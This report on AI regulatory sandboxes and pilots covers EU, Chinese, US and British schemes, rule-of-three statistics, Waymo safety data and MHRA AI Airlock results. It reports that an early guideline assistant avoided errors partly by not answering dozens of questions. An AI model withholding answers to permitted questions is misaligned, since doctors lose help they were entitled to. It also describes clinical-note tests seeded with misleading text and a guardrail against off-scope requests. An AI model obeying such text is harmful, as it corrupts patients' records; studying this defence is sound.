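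Originally these tests were open only to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended them to products such as medical devices, which must still follow their own testing laws. For the national frameworks that cover vehicles and some other products, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a* carries over most of the conditions, including consent, but not the condition about reversing decisions. That omission is sensible because nobody can undo a car's braking. Consent is harder to apply on a road, because a passenger can sign a form but a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car has not agreed to the test. The Act counts only people who "participate" in the test as subjects.

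### How many European sandboxes are running?

In August 2025 the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern found only one national sandbox running, in Spain, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Five countries were building theirs, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and by December the Spanish authority had published guidelines based on the experience. The Regulatory Review still counted only one running sandbox in May 2026. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had also counted Denmark's as operational, but it concentrates on data protection, so the total depends on how much of the AI Act a sandbox has to cover to count.

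Countries that wait until the deadline of 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox will leave firms only four months before the duties for credit models and similar systems begin. The European Parliamentary Research Service also warns that firms may choose the least strict sandbox. Taking part in one country has the same legal effect in all the others, so a lenient authority could influence which products reach patients and borrowers across the Union. In December 2025 the Commission published draft common rules meant to prevent this. The EU's AI Office may also open a sandbox of its own, with priority for smaller firms, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

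### China's pilot of ethics review

In May 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a trial of a safeguard, AI ethics review, in provinces that host its pilot zones for industrial AI, which are separate from the science ministry's zones of 2019. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) listed discrimination by algorithms and emotional dependence on AI among the risks that prompted it. The trial ran from 1 June to 30 November, and each province nominated one or two cities, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In August the ministry said it was organising reviews in several cities, Beijing News (2026) reported. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) described the reviews as compulsory for companies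 and research institutions.

The procedure comes from March 2026 trial measures that ten government departments issued jointly, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures cover AI research and development that could create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, health or the environment. The project's leader explains how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who will use it, and provides a risk assessment and an emergency plan.

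The organisation's ethics committee then reviews the project. At least five members must attend, with expertise in AI, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a capable committee sends the project to a local review centre. The reviewers consider whether the benefits justify the risks, whether the training data are biased, whether users can step in and control the system, and how well it protects privacy. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. They check approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

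For projects on a national list of riskier activities, the province or a ministry convenes a second panel of experts, and follow-up checks take place every six months. This reduces the conflict of interest in having a company's own committee review its work. The measures also bar a review centre from doing both reviews of the same project. But a project can skip the second panel if it already falls under a licensing or registration system that includes an ethics check.

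During the trial, provinces had to hold at least three of these expert reviews. Three is enough to test whether the forms and deadlines work, but far too few to show how often reviewers miss a dangerous project. The reviewers also mostly judge plans, and a diagnostic system with a sensible plan can still misread scans. The ministry promised recognition, publicity and favourable funding to regions that did well, which gives a city some reason to report that its reviews went smoothly.

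### A federal sandbox in the United States

IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports regulatory sandboxes throughout the United States. The plan is a policy document, and a state such as Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of federal regulations. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. A European test outside a sandbox has to end after twelve months. In ten years a company could build a national business on its waiver, which would then be very hard to withdraw. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

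### What the common safeguards are for

A cap on users limits the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed yet. If a system makes a dangerous error once in 500 cases, a pilot with 250 patients will probably produce one such error or none, while a launch to 100,000 would produce about 200. A cap does little if the patients are especially likely to be harmed, so pilots often also exclude children, pregnant women or people who take several medicines.

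Human review is meant to catch individual mistakes, such as a wrong dose that a doctor spots before the pharmacy fills the order. Reviewers check one case at a time, so they are bad at finding patterns. A loan officer who checks 30 refusals may find each one reasonable and never notice that the model refuses applicants from one district twice as often as applicants with the same income from other districts.

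Logs can reveal such a pattern. A useful log records what the system received, which version was running, what it recommended and what the human did next. Without the version number, an investigator may spend weeks trying to reproduce an error in software that the company has since replaced. Investigators also need the record of the human's action to tell whether the reviewer missed the error or caught it but was overruled by a colleague.

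Incident reporting is meant to catch faults that look like isolated cases to the people who see them. Software used at three hospitals may miss the same drug interaction in one patient at each, and each hospital may put it down to an unusual case. A regulator that receives all three reports can see the connection. This depends on staff recognising an incident and being willing to report it, and a hospital that has publicly promoted its new system may be slow to report its faults.

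Insurance can pay damages when a company loses in court and can't pay them itself. This is a real risk with start-ups, which run many pilots and may have little money beyond their last round of investment. The AI Act's articles on sandboxes and real-world tests keep the company liable but do not require it to carry insurance, so a patient could have a valid claim against a company with no assets. Requiring insurance would also involve an insurer with its own money at stake, although a small firm might not find one willing to cover a new product at a price it could afford.

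Stopping rules protect against wishful thinking. After months of work, a company and its regulator may explain away each bad result as a special case. This is harder if they agreed beforehand to stop the pilot after, say, two dangerous recommendations in the first 250 cases. The AI Act requires action after a serious incident but sets no such limit, so an authority that wants one has to put it in the plan.

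The other safeguards are hard to use unless the pilot site can return to its old procedure. Suppose a hospital lets its night radiologist go because the software reads the scans, and a month later the regulator suspends the software. Scans still arrive every night, but the radiologist who used to read them is gone. The hospital will press the regulator to lift the suspension, and the regulator will know that patients are waiting. The regulator should therefore require the hospital to keep the radiologist for the length of the pilot, since the hospital may not do so voluntarily when it removes much of the saving.

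### Why reviewers miss errors

Officials rely on human review more than on the other safeguards, but there is good evidence that reviewers predictably make more mistakes when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions from what the researchers presented as an AI system. In the main set of 40 cases, the researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

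Experience helps, but even the best group got most of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment does not show how often this happens in a hospital. Radiologists might take more care with their own patients than with the old X-rays they graded here. But almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, which gave them plenty of chances to become suspicious. A product good enough for a pilot should be wrong much less often, so its reviewers may well be less alert.

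Human review is less reliable when time is short. A doctor who has to approve 200 prescription renewals in two hours has 36 seconds for each, which is enough to read the recommendation but hardly enough to check it against the patient's record. The doctor may also see only the text the software extracted. In that case, if the software misread the label on a pill bottle, the doctor can't catch the mistake however carefully they read.

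One remedy, borrowed from silent running, is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the machine's, but that takes about as long as doing the work without AI. A quicker one is to mix in some deliberately wrong recommendations and withdraw them before they can do harm. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the pilot's supervisor knows that review stops roughly 60 percent of errors of that kind and can decide whether that is enough. The AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary capacity, training and authority", and this test would show whether they also catch mistakes.

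### Do sandboxes weaken protection?

Critics object that sandboxes expose people to risks that the ordinary rules would have protected them from. The Regulatory Review reports a complaint that Britain's sandbox for financial technology creates a façade of legitimacy without properly addressing systemic risk. It also points out that in health care and employment, individuals bear the consequences of a failed test. A patient who hears that the government is supervising a product may reasonably assume it has found the product safe.

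Supporters often answer with figures from the same British programme. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies that completed testing successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that the average time to authorisation fell by 40 percent. This suggests sandboxes benefit the companies in them, though firms that complete a test successfully were probably stronger to begin with. The figures don't show whether customers lost less money or suffered fewer errors.

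A better answer is that without the sandbox, people would often use AI unsupervised. A bank that may lawfully introduce a new model will probably do so whether or not a regulator is watching, and a patient who can't get advice from a supervised medical system may ask a general chatbot instead. In those cases the sandbox adds logs, incident reports and someone with the power to stop the test, and the people affected lose very little.

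This answer is much weaker for waivers. Without the waiver, the company would have to obey the rule and the patient would see a doctor. But some patients would run out of blood pressure tablets before they could get an appointment. Whether the waiver leaves patients safer depends on how many are in that position, which a government can count before the pilot begins.

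## How much can a pilot show about rare failures?

The worst errors tend to be rare and pilots tend to be small, so estimating how many patients the software would seriously harm is much harder than estimating how many a waiver would help. If a pilot ends without a serious error, the system may be safe, or it may be dangerous and have avoided one by chance.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a clean record proves. Suppose the software makes a serious error in a proportion p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n cases all go well is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any error rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject, called the 95 percent upper bound, solves

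(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 patients go through a pilot without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Among a million patients, that would be 3,000 serious errors. The real number may be far lower, but the pilot can't show that.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from their keyhole operations. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and said it applied to samples of more than 30. Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. In one guideline, the European Medicines Agency accepts 100 patients followed for a year as a minimum, because if none has a serious side effect, the yearly rate is probably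 no more than 3 percent. The agency expects about 1,500 people in total to take a new drug during testing, so a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 would most likely not appear.

In Utah, a clean record over the first 250 patients would leave an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the failure rate. If the next 1,000 also went well, the bound would fall to 0.24 percent. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, called these reviews meaningful safeguards. They are meaningful safeguards against errors that happen in several percent of cases. But a Doctronic co-founder told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. If 20,000 did, a failure rate of 1.2 percent would affect 240 of them.

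The rule also depends on what counts as a serious error. Fierce Healthcare reported that in the pilot's first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the software recommended. Some of the other 9 percent may have been differences of opinion about an overdue blood test, and some may have been dangerous. Unless somebody defines a serious error before the pilot starts, a company can report none by classifying each bad case as minor.

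Some statisticians dislike the rule because it ignores everything known before the pilot. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean record with earlier evidence, on the grounds that "it is better to be candid than conservative". This is reasonable if the earlier evidence comes from the same task, though a regulator would have to decide how far to trust evidence that the company produced. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the bounds mislead when people use them to compare options. If one product has a clean record over 100 patients and another over 1,000, their upper bounds are 3 and 0.3 percent, but that difference comes only from the size of the pilots and doesn't suggest that the first product is ten times as dangerous.

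### How many miles without a death?

Fatal crashes are so rare that applying the rule to them requires very long test distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour.

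Even then, the test driving would have shown only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to support stronger claims, and to assess injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
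| Its own rate to within 20 percent, if that rate is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row assumes 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that RAND and others used an approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the 11 billion mile figure, because about 99 people would die over that distance, and the 275 million mile figure doesn't use the approximation.

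When the RAND report came out, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it presumably passed 275 million in July. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had covered more than 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles) by the end of October, according to Yang Liang's *Baidu Q3 Earnings* (2026). That total does not separate driverless trips from trips with a safety driver.

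The 275 million miles are enough only if they are free of deaths. By the same method, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 580 million. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The human figure includes deaths regardless of fault, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Counting it in full would be slightly unfair to Waymo, since the human figure spreads a death in a two-car crash over the miles of both cars. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant one.

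At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. A fleet of 100,000 cars would get there sooner, but it would be too large to count as a pilot. An engineer in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, pointed out that a fleet of that size, with each car driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

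### The cost of a comparison

Governments usually want to know whether AI does better than existing practice, and showing that it does takes far more cases than compiling a record with no serious errors. Suppose doctors make a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 prescription renewals, and software would cut that to 1 in 2,000. With 1,000 patients in each group, the doctors would make one error on average and the software half an error, so the software could easily do worse by chance even though it is safer.

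A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, each group needs about 47,000 cases, and even then the expected result is only about 47 errors in one group and 24 in the other. If the software cut errors by a quarter instead of a half, each group would need about 220,000 cases. Very few pilots come near even 47,000 per group, although a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening did.

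Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but that could be chance. It had none there in 8.6 million miles, and human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

### Why 2,000 patients can count as 336

The calculations so far treat every case as independent. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, gives independence and a constant probability of error as conditions for the rule of three. Patients in one hospital are not independent, because they share scanners, staff and local habits. If the software works badly with an old scanner, it will work badly for patient after patient, while a hospital with a new scanner may never see the problem.

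Statisticians call this clustering, and they correct for it by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases at each site. The Greek letter ρ (rho) measures how much more alike two cases from the same site are than two cases from different sites. It is 0 if sharing a site makes no difference and 1 if all cases at a site turn out the same way. Take 20 hospitals with 100 patients each and a ρ of 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 2,000 patients carry about as much information as 336 independent ones. After a clean record, the upper bound is then roughly 0.9 percent instead of 0.15 percent.

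Recruiting more patients at the same hospitals hardly helps. With 1,000 patients at each, the total rises to 20,000, but the effective number rises only to about 393. Spreading the original 2,000 patients over 200 hospitals, with ten at each, would raise it to about 1,380. A ministry that can afford only a fixed number of cases should therefore spread them widely, although each new site adds installation and training costs. Nobody knows ρ before the pilot, and it may well be lower than 0.05 for very rare errors, so evaluators should try several values.

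Software errors can cluster in ways unrelated to site. If the software misreads the label on one manufacturer's tablets, it may do so for everyone who takes them, and a pilot with 300 patients on another manufacturer's tablets would not reveal the fault. Evaluators should check how many different drugs, label designs and types of patient the pilot covered, as well as how many people took part.

### What a larger sample does not fix

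Suppose the software makes a serious error in 1 of 1,000 cases at the pilot hospitals and in 4 of 1,000 elsewhere. A million pilot cases would give a very precise estimate of the pilot hospitals' error rate, but a government that assumed the same rate elsewhere would underestimate the true rate there by a factor of four.

A pilot can make a product look better than it would in wider use, because sites and staff often volunteer. A radiologist who asked to try the software will probably learn where it goes wrong and report its faults. A colleague who has to use it two years later may ignore it or accept whatever it suggests. A pilot can also understate a product's benefits. A well-staffed hospital may gain little from software that reads scans, while a rural hospital with no radiologist at night could gain a lot from it, even if the software made somewhat more errors there.

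Pilots also tend to leave out the hard cases. Doctronic's software may not change a treatment plan, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and it refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. These precautions are sensible, but they limit what the results can show. Fortune reported that the founders hope to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics. A renewal relies on a diagnosis a doctor has already made, so even a thousand successful renewals of blood pressure tablets would be almost no evidence that the software can judge whether a patient has a bacterial infection, as it would have to do before prescribing an antibiotic.

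Driving pilots can also leave out the harder conditions. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on motorways to include them, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo does adjust the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This makes the comparison within Phoenix fairer, but it can't show how the cars would handle an icy road in Minnesota.

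People pay closer attention during a pilot, too. When a permit depends on the first few hundred cases, the company is likely to have engineers ready to look at anything odd. A pharmacist who queries a strange prescription may speak to one of them within minutes. After a national launch, the pharmacist might have to wait on a helpline and give up. More of the software's errors would then reach patients, even if the software were just as reliable as before.

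Conditions change after the pilot ends, which breaks the rule's assumption of a constant error rate. Becker's Hospital Review mentions a concern that people with addictions could manipulate automated systems to get drugs. Hardly anyone in a pilot with a few hundred users will have worked out which answers lead to a renewal, but some people among a million users will have, and they will tell others. Fraudsters have even more reason to adapt. A criminal gains little by studying a fraud detector that covers 2 percent of a bank's payments and a great deal once it covers them all, so a detector may perform best during its pilot. Road layouts and software also change over time.

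Some harms can't appear until many institutions use the same model. If ten banks each wrongly refuse a tenth of good borrowers, and their mistakes are independent, a good borrower who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being refused everywhere. If all ten banks use the same model and give it the same data, the chance is one in ten. A pilot at one bank would find a 10 percent error rate in both cases. Similarly, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital gains little if its software misses the same tumour.

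### Partial remedies

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety. They recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in, but warned that some uncertainty would remain.

Evaluators can learn more from a small pilot by counting near misses, such as hard braking or a wrong dose that a doctor corrects in time. If these are 100 times as common as injuries, a pilot yields 100 times as many events to study. Near misses can also reveal dangers that injury counts don't show. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether a Waymo software fix had stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash counts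 alone would not have revealed the problem.

Evaluators use near misses to avoid waiting for injuries, but they can't check how near misses relate to harm until enough injuries have happened. A car that brakes hard less often may have become better at anticipating hazards, or it may no longer detect some of the pedestrians it should brake for. A company can also tune its software to improve the count without making anyone safer.

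Simulation produces rare situations on demand. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of crashes people cause. But the sample contained only human crashes, so it could not include crashes that only a driverless car would have, such as one caused by a faulty sensor. The results also depend on how realistically the simulated cars and pedestrians react, and Waymo ran the test on its own software.

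Randomised introduction avoids the bias of relying on volunteers, provided the ministry draws the hospitals from all those that will eventually use the software. In a stepped version, every hospital gets the software but a lottery decides the order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This is fairer than starting with the most eager hospitals, and it adds little delay if the supplier could not have installed the software everywhere at once.

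A stepped introduction does not make rare errors more common, however. The comparison above needed 47,000 patients in each group, and with 1,000 patients per hospital, clustering doubles that to about 94,000 even if ρ is only 0.001. The design also assumes that every hospital will eventually get the software, which makes it awkward to stop halfway. And while half the country is still waiting, nobody can observe what happens when everyone uses the same model.

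Monitoring after expansion covers the places, patients and shared failures that the pilot left out. But by then people are already exposed to the harm, and monitoring depends on good records. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found the crash data encouraging, although its president said the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. The IIHS researchers also noted that the reporting thresholds changed in June 2025. A fall in reported crashes after that date could partly reflect the new rules.

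Checking a random sample of cases often misses rare errors. Suppose Doctronic's software renews 20,000 prescriptions a year, doctors review 10 percent of them, and one renewal in 5,000 is dangerous. About four renewals a year would be dangerous, and the chance that the reviewers would see none of them is roughly two in three. The state would probably find more by looking at patients who went to hospital soon after a renewal, but it would have to link the company's records to the hospitals'.

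## What have medical pilots found?

Medical tests of AI range in size from a few hundred questions put to British software to a study of about 460,000 women in German breast screening. They also differ in how the AI's answer is used. Britain's AI Airlock does not use it to treat patients. In Swedish and German breast screening, a radiologist sees it before deciding whether to call a woman back. In the later phases of Utah's pilot, it can go straight to a pharmacy.

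### How the AI Airlock chose its products

In 2024, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox for "AI as a medical device", meaning software that the law regulates as a medical device because it uses AI for a medical purpose. British device law dates from 2002 and was written largely for products that do one fixed thing the same way every time. MHRA wanted to find out where that causes problems.

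The first call for applications ran for two weeks in autumn 2024 and drew about 40. Two staff judged each one separately, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The product had to offer a possible benefit to patients, be new or have a new use, raise a problem for regulators and be ready for testing. For anything beyond a workshop, the firm also needed its own data and place to test. Taking part was free, but firms paid for their own studies, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*. MHRA shortlisted nine applicants and chose five, of which four finished. The fifth, Lenus Health, was working on software to predict risk in patients with chronic lung disease, but went into administration and withdrew.

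In summer 2025 the second round drew 51 applications, and MHRA chose seven products. About three quarters of the applicants in each round were small firms. Because MHRA looked for products that raised problems, the chosen products' results can't show how well medical AI works in general.

MHRA built the second round of its AI Airlock around three regulatory problems, with two or three products for each (*AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

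The first problem is keeping software within its intended purpose. The maker's statement of that purpose largely determines whether the software is regulated as a medical device, and how strictly. Experts at a workshop considered a weight-loss coaching chatbot from Numan, an online clinic. They saw general advice on diet and exercise as harmless, but thought the chatbot looked much more like a medical device once it explained a patient's own blood results. A disclaimer did little to change their minds. TORTUS, whose software writes up consultations, worked on the same problem.

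The second is how to measure the performance of AI that reads laboratory samples. Octopath's software found 32 percent more dividing cells in tissue than pathologists did, and chemical staining supported a high proportion of the extra finds. If the software is judged against the pathologists' count, all the extra finds are scored as errors, including those that staining supported.

The third is how to monitor a product in use and control updates to it, for instance through a plan agreed in advance. Eye2Gene, which helps to diagnose inherited eye diseases, has so few patients that a fall in accuracy could take a long time to show. For DeepX Health, whose software sorts possible skin cancers by urgency, a good average could hide poor results on dark skin, and Britain has few images of dark skin to check against. The last product summarises a patient's stay in hospital and came from NHS England,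 which runs the health service in England.

### What counted as a test

The Airlock has three kinds of test. A "simulation" is a workshop where regulators, doctors, engineers and patients talk through scenarios. Four of the seven products in the second round had only this kind of test. In a "virtual" test, the firm runs its software on stored or artificial data. In a "real-world" test, the software runs where people would use it, but plays no part in decisions about patients.

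MHRA applies the last label to tests on past or synthetic data, and states that the other three products all had real-world tests. The participants' own accounts, in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), don't support this. Panakeia, a pathology company, wrote that it did no testing in a clinical or operational environment, and NHS England used synthetic notes in a virtual hospital. Only TORTUS describes a test on live consultations, and that test was silent running, so none of the seven projects was a pilot in the strict sense.

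Official sources also give different end dates for the second round. MHRA's summary gives March 2026, but its timeline shows testing and analysis continuing into April and May. The web page for MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* gives May. The British financial year ends in March, so the earlier date is probably when a budget ended and the later one when the work ended.

### Invented statements in clinical notes

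TORTUS records a consultation, transcribes it and has a language model draft the clinical note. The doctor must review the draft before it enters the patient's record. Hospitals, ambulance crews and general practices already use the product. It is in the lowest risk class, so its maker certifies it and no outside body checks how the maker monitors it.

The company tested two safeguards already in the product. The Shell compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript doesn't support. The Context Guardrail screens anything the doctor types in, to block requests the software isn't meant to handle, such as adding a likely diagnosis.

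TORTUS first tested the safeguards on simulated consultations, each containing text meant to mislead the software. It then ran 580 real consultations through a parallel system, with each safeguard on and off, without changing the note the doctor received. A program split each draft note into short pieces and searched the transcript for support for each one. If it found none, TORTUS used a second language model to assess whether the piece could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. The table shows the share of notes with at least one unsupported piece assessed as able to affect a clinical decision.

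| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both simulations and real consultations. The Guardrail helped in simulations but had no statistically significant effect in real consultations, probably because doctors rarely try to trick their note-taking software. A firm can therefore report a large improvement in simulations, by defending against attacks it wrote itself, without reducing the errors that patients face.

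One draft from the simulations stated that a patient had "no known chemical or asbestos exposure at work", but nothing in the transcript supported this. A doctor who relied on the draft might not consider a lung disease caused by the patient's job.

The 20 percent figure is closest to ordinary use, but it probably overstates the danger. With both safeguards off, about 3.0 percent of the pieces in real notes lacked support, and the judging model flagged 2.9 percent as able to affect a decision. The two figures come from samples of different sizes, but they suggest that the model flagged nearly every invention as serious. In the simulations with both safeguards on, only 0.3 percent of notes had an invention that could affect a diagnosis, and 1 percent had one that could affect a prescription. The rest fell under "other".

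TORTUS also reports that 98.9 percent of the pieces in real notes had support when both safeguards were on. This can be consistent with one bad note in five, because a note contains many pieces. If each note has 40 pieces and each piece has a 1.1 percent chance of being invented, more than a third of notes will contain at least one invented piece.

How doctors use the draft matters as much as these rates. Experts at the Airlock's workshops expected doctors to read less closely as the notes improved. Some wanted fewer than one transcription error in 100, while clinicians admitted they couldn't promise better than 99 percent accuracy themselves. TORTUS did not compare its drafts with notes doctors wrote unaided, so its study can't show whether adopting the software makes a practice's records better or worse.

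### When one AI marks another

TORTUS used a language model to mark notes because it can mark thousands overnight, but results from other Airlock projects are a reason to be careful with such marks. In the first round, Philips had a language model rate the summaries at the end of X-ray and scan reports, and two radiologists each checked 70 ratings. MHRA reports that the radiologists disagreed with the model in 35 of 140 checks on accuracy and 49 of 140 on completeness. The model also tended to rate summaries higher if they contained recommendations, even ones the radiologists thought inappropriate, such as advice to operate.

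NHS England ran one set of notes through its summarising and marking software 500 times. The completeness scores varied widely, and NHS England acknowledged that it had not yet calibrated the scoring model.

An unreliable judge distorts a comparison less than an absolute figure, because a judge that is too strict will usually be too strict with both versions of a product. So the finding that the Shell roughly halved the number of suspect notes is more believable than the figure of 20 percent. But the Shell and the test that measured its success both look for statements that the transcript doesn't support. If both miss the same kind of invented statement, those statements will remain in the notes without being counted.

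### Sensitivity and specificity

Panakeia's software predicts from images of a bowel tumour whether it has a particular fault in DNA repair. Laboratories normally check for this fault with a separate test. The company ran the software on samples from 791 patients at a hospital in Leeds, and the person operating it did not know the laboratory results.

Panakeia reported the two measures that medical researchers usually report for a test like this. The test's sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that it correctly flags, was 97.9 percent. Its specificity, the share of cases without the condition that it correctly clears, was 93.8 percent.

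Despite these figures, about three in ten of the tumours the software flagged did not have the fault. Only 12 percent of the samples had it, so even a low rate of false alarms among the rest produced many wrong flags. The software is much better at ruling the fault out than at confirming it, and was right 99.65 percent of the time when it cleared a tumour.

The result is less certain than it looks because the software classified a fifth of the images as "indeterminate", and the sensitivity was calculated only from the others. This does no harm if the laboratory tests the indeterminate samples in the usual way, but a hospital can't directly compare this sensitivity with that of a test that always gives an answer.

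Panakeia also appears to have calculated its percentages from images rather than patients. They fit 274 correct answers on 280 images of tumours with the fault, out of 2,636 images in total. At a rate of 12 percent, only about 95 patients had such a tumour. Images from the same patient resemble each other, so the true sensitivity could easily lie outside the company's range of 95.4 to 99.2 percent.

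### A guideline assistant and a change in Glasgow

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, from the first round, answers doctors' questions by searching official British guidelines and using a language model to word the answer. The company compared 436 of its answers with 436 from ChatGPT-4o, a general chatbot. Doctors who didn't know which system they were using found 23 hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, in the chatbot's answers and none in SmartGuideline's. By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true hallucination rate could still be as high as 0.7 percent.

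SmartGuideline also had an advantage because the questions came from the guidelines and the drug handbook it searches. A patient with three diseases and a combination of drugs that no guideline discusses would be a harder test.

An early version avoided making things up partly by not answering. It failed to respond to 35 of 413 questions, while the chatbot responded to all 80 of its questions. The later version failed to respond to only 5 of 436. Oddly, it could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, yet gave no answer to a question about "referral criteria". AutoMedica rated a missing answer as carrying no clinical risk. That rating is fair if the doctor then opens the guideline, but less so if a hurried doctor guesses.

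Newton's Tree, another firm in the first round, makes a dashboard that tracks the quality of the images an AI product receives, the results the product gives and how often staff agree with them. The company tried the dashboard with chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow, where four people at each site read old X-rays with the AI's suggestions. In early results, the Glasgow readers agreed with the AI more often over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same.

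MHRA took this as a sign of over-reliance in Glasgow. All four readers there were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience, and all four worked office hours. Over-reliance is plausible, given how badly inexperienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions. But the two groups differed in both experience and working hours, so nobody can tell which mattered, and with four readers a single person could account for the trend. The trainees might also have learned when the AI was right. Newton's Tree would need to show that they agreed more often with its mistakes to rule that out.

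### Firms that test themselves

In the second round, MHRA helped the firms choose their questions and advised them on methods. The firms then ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves, as MHRA states on the first page of the case studies.

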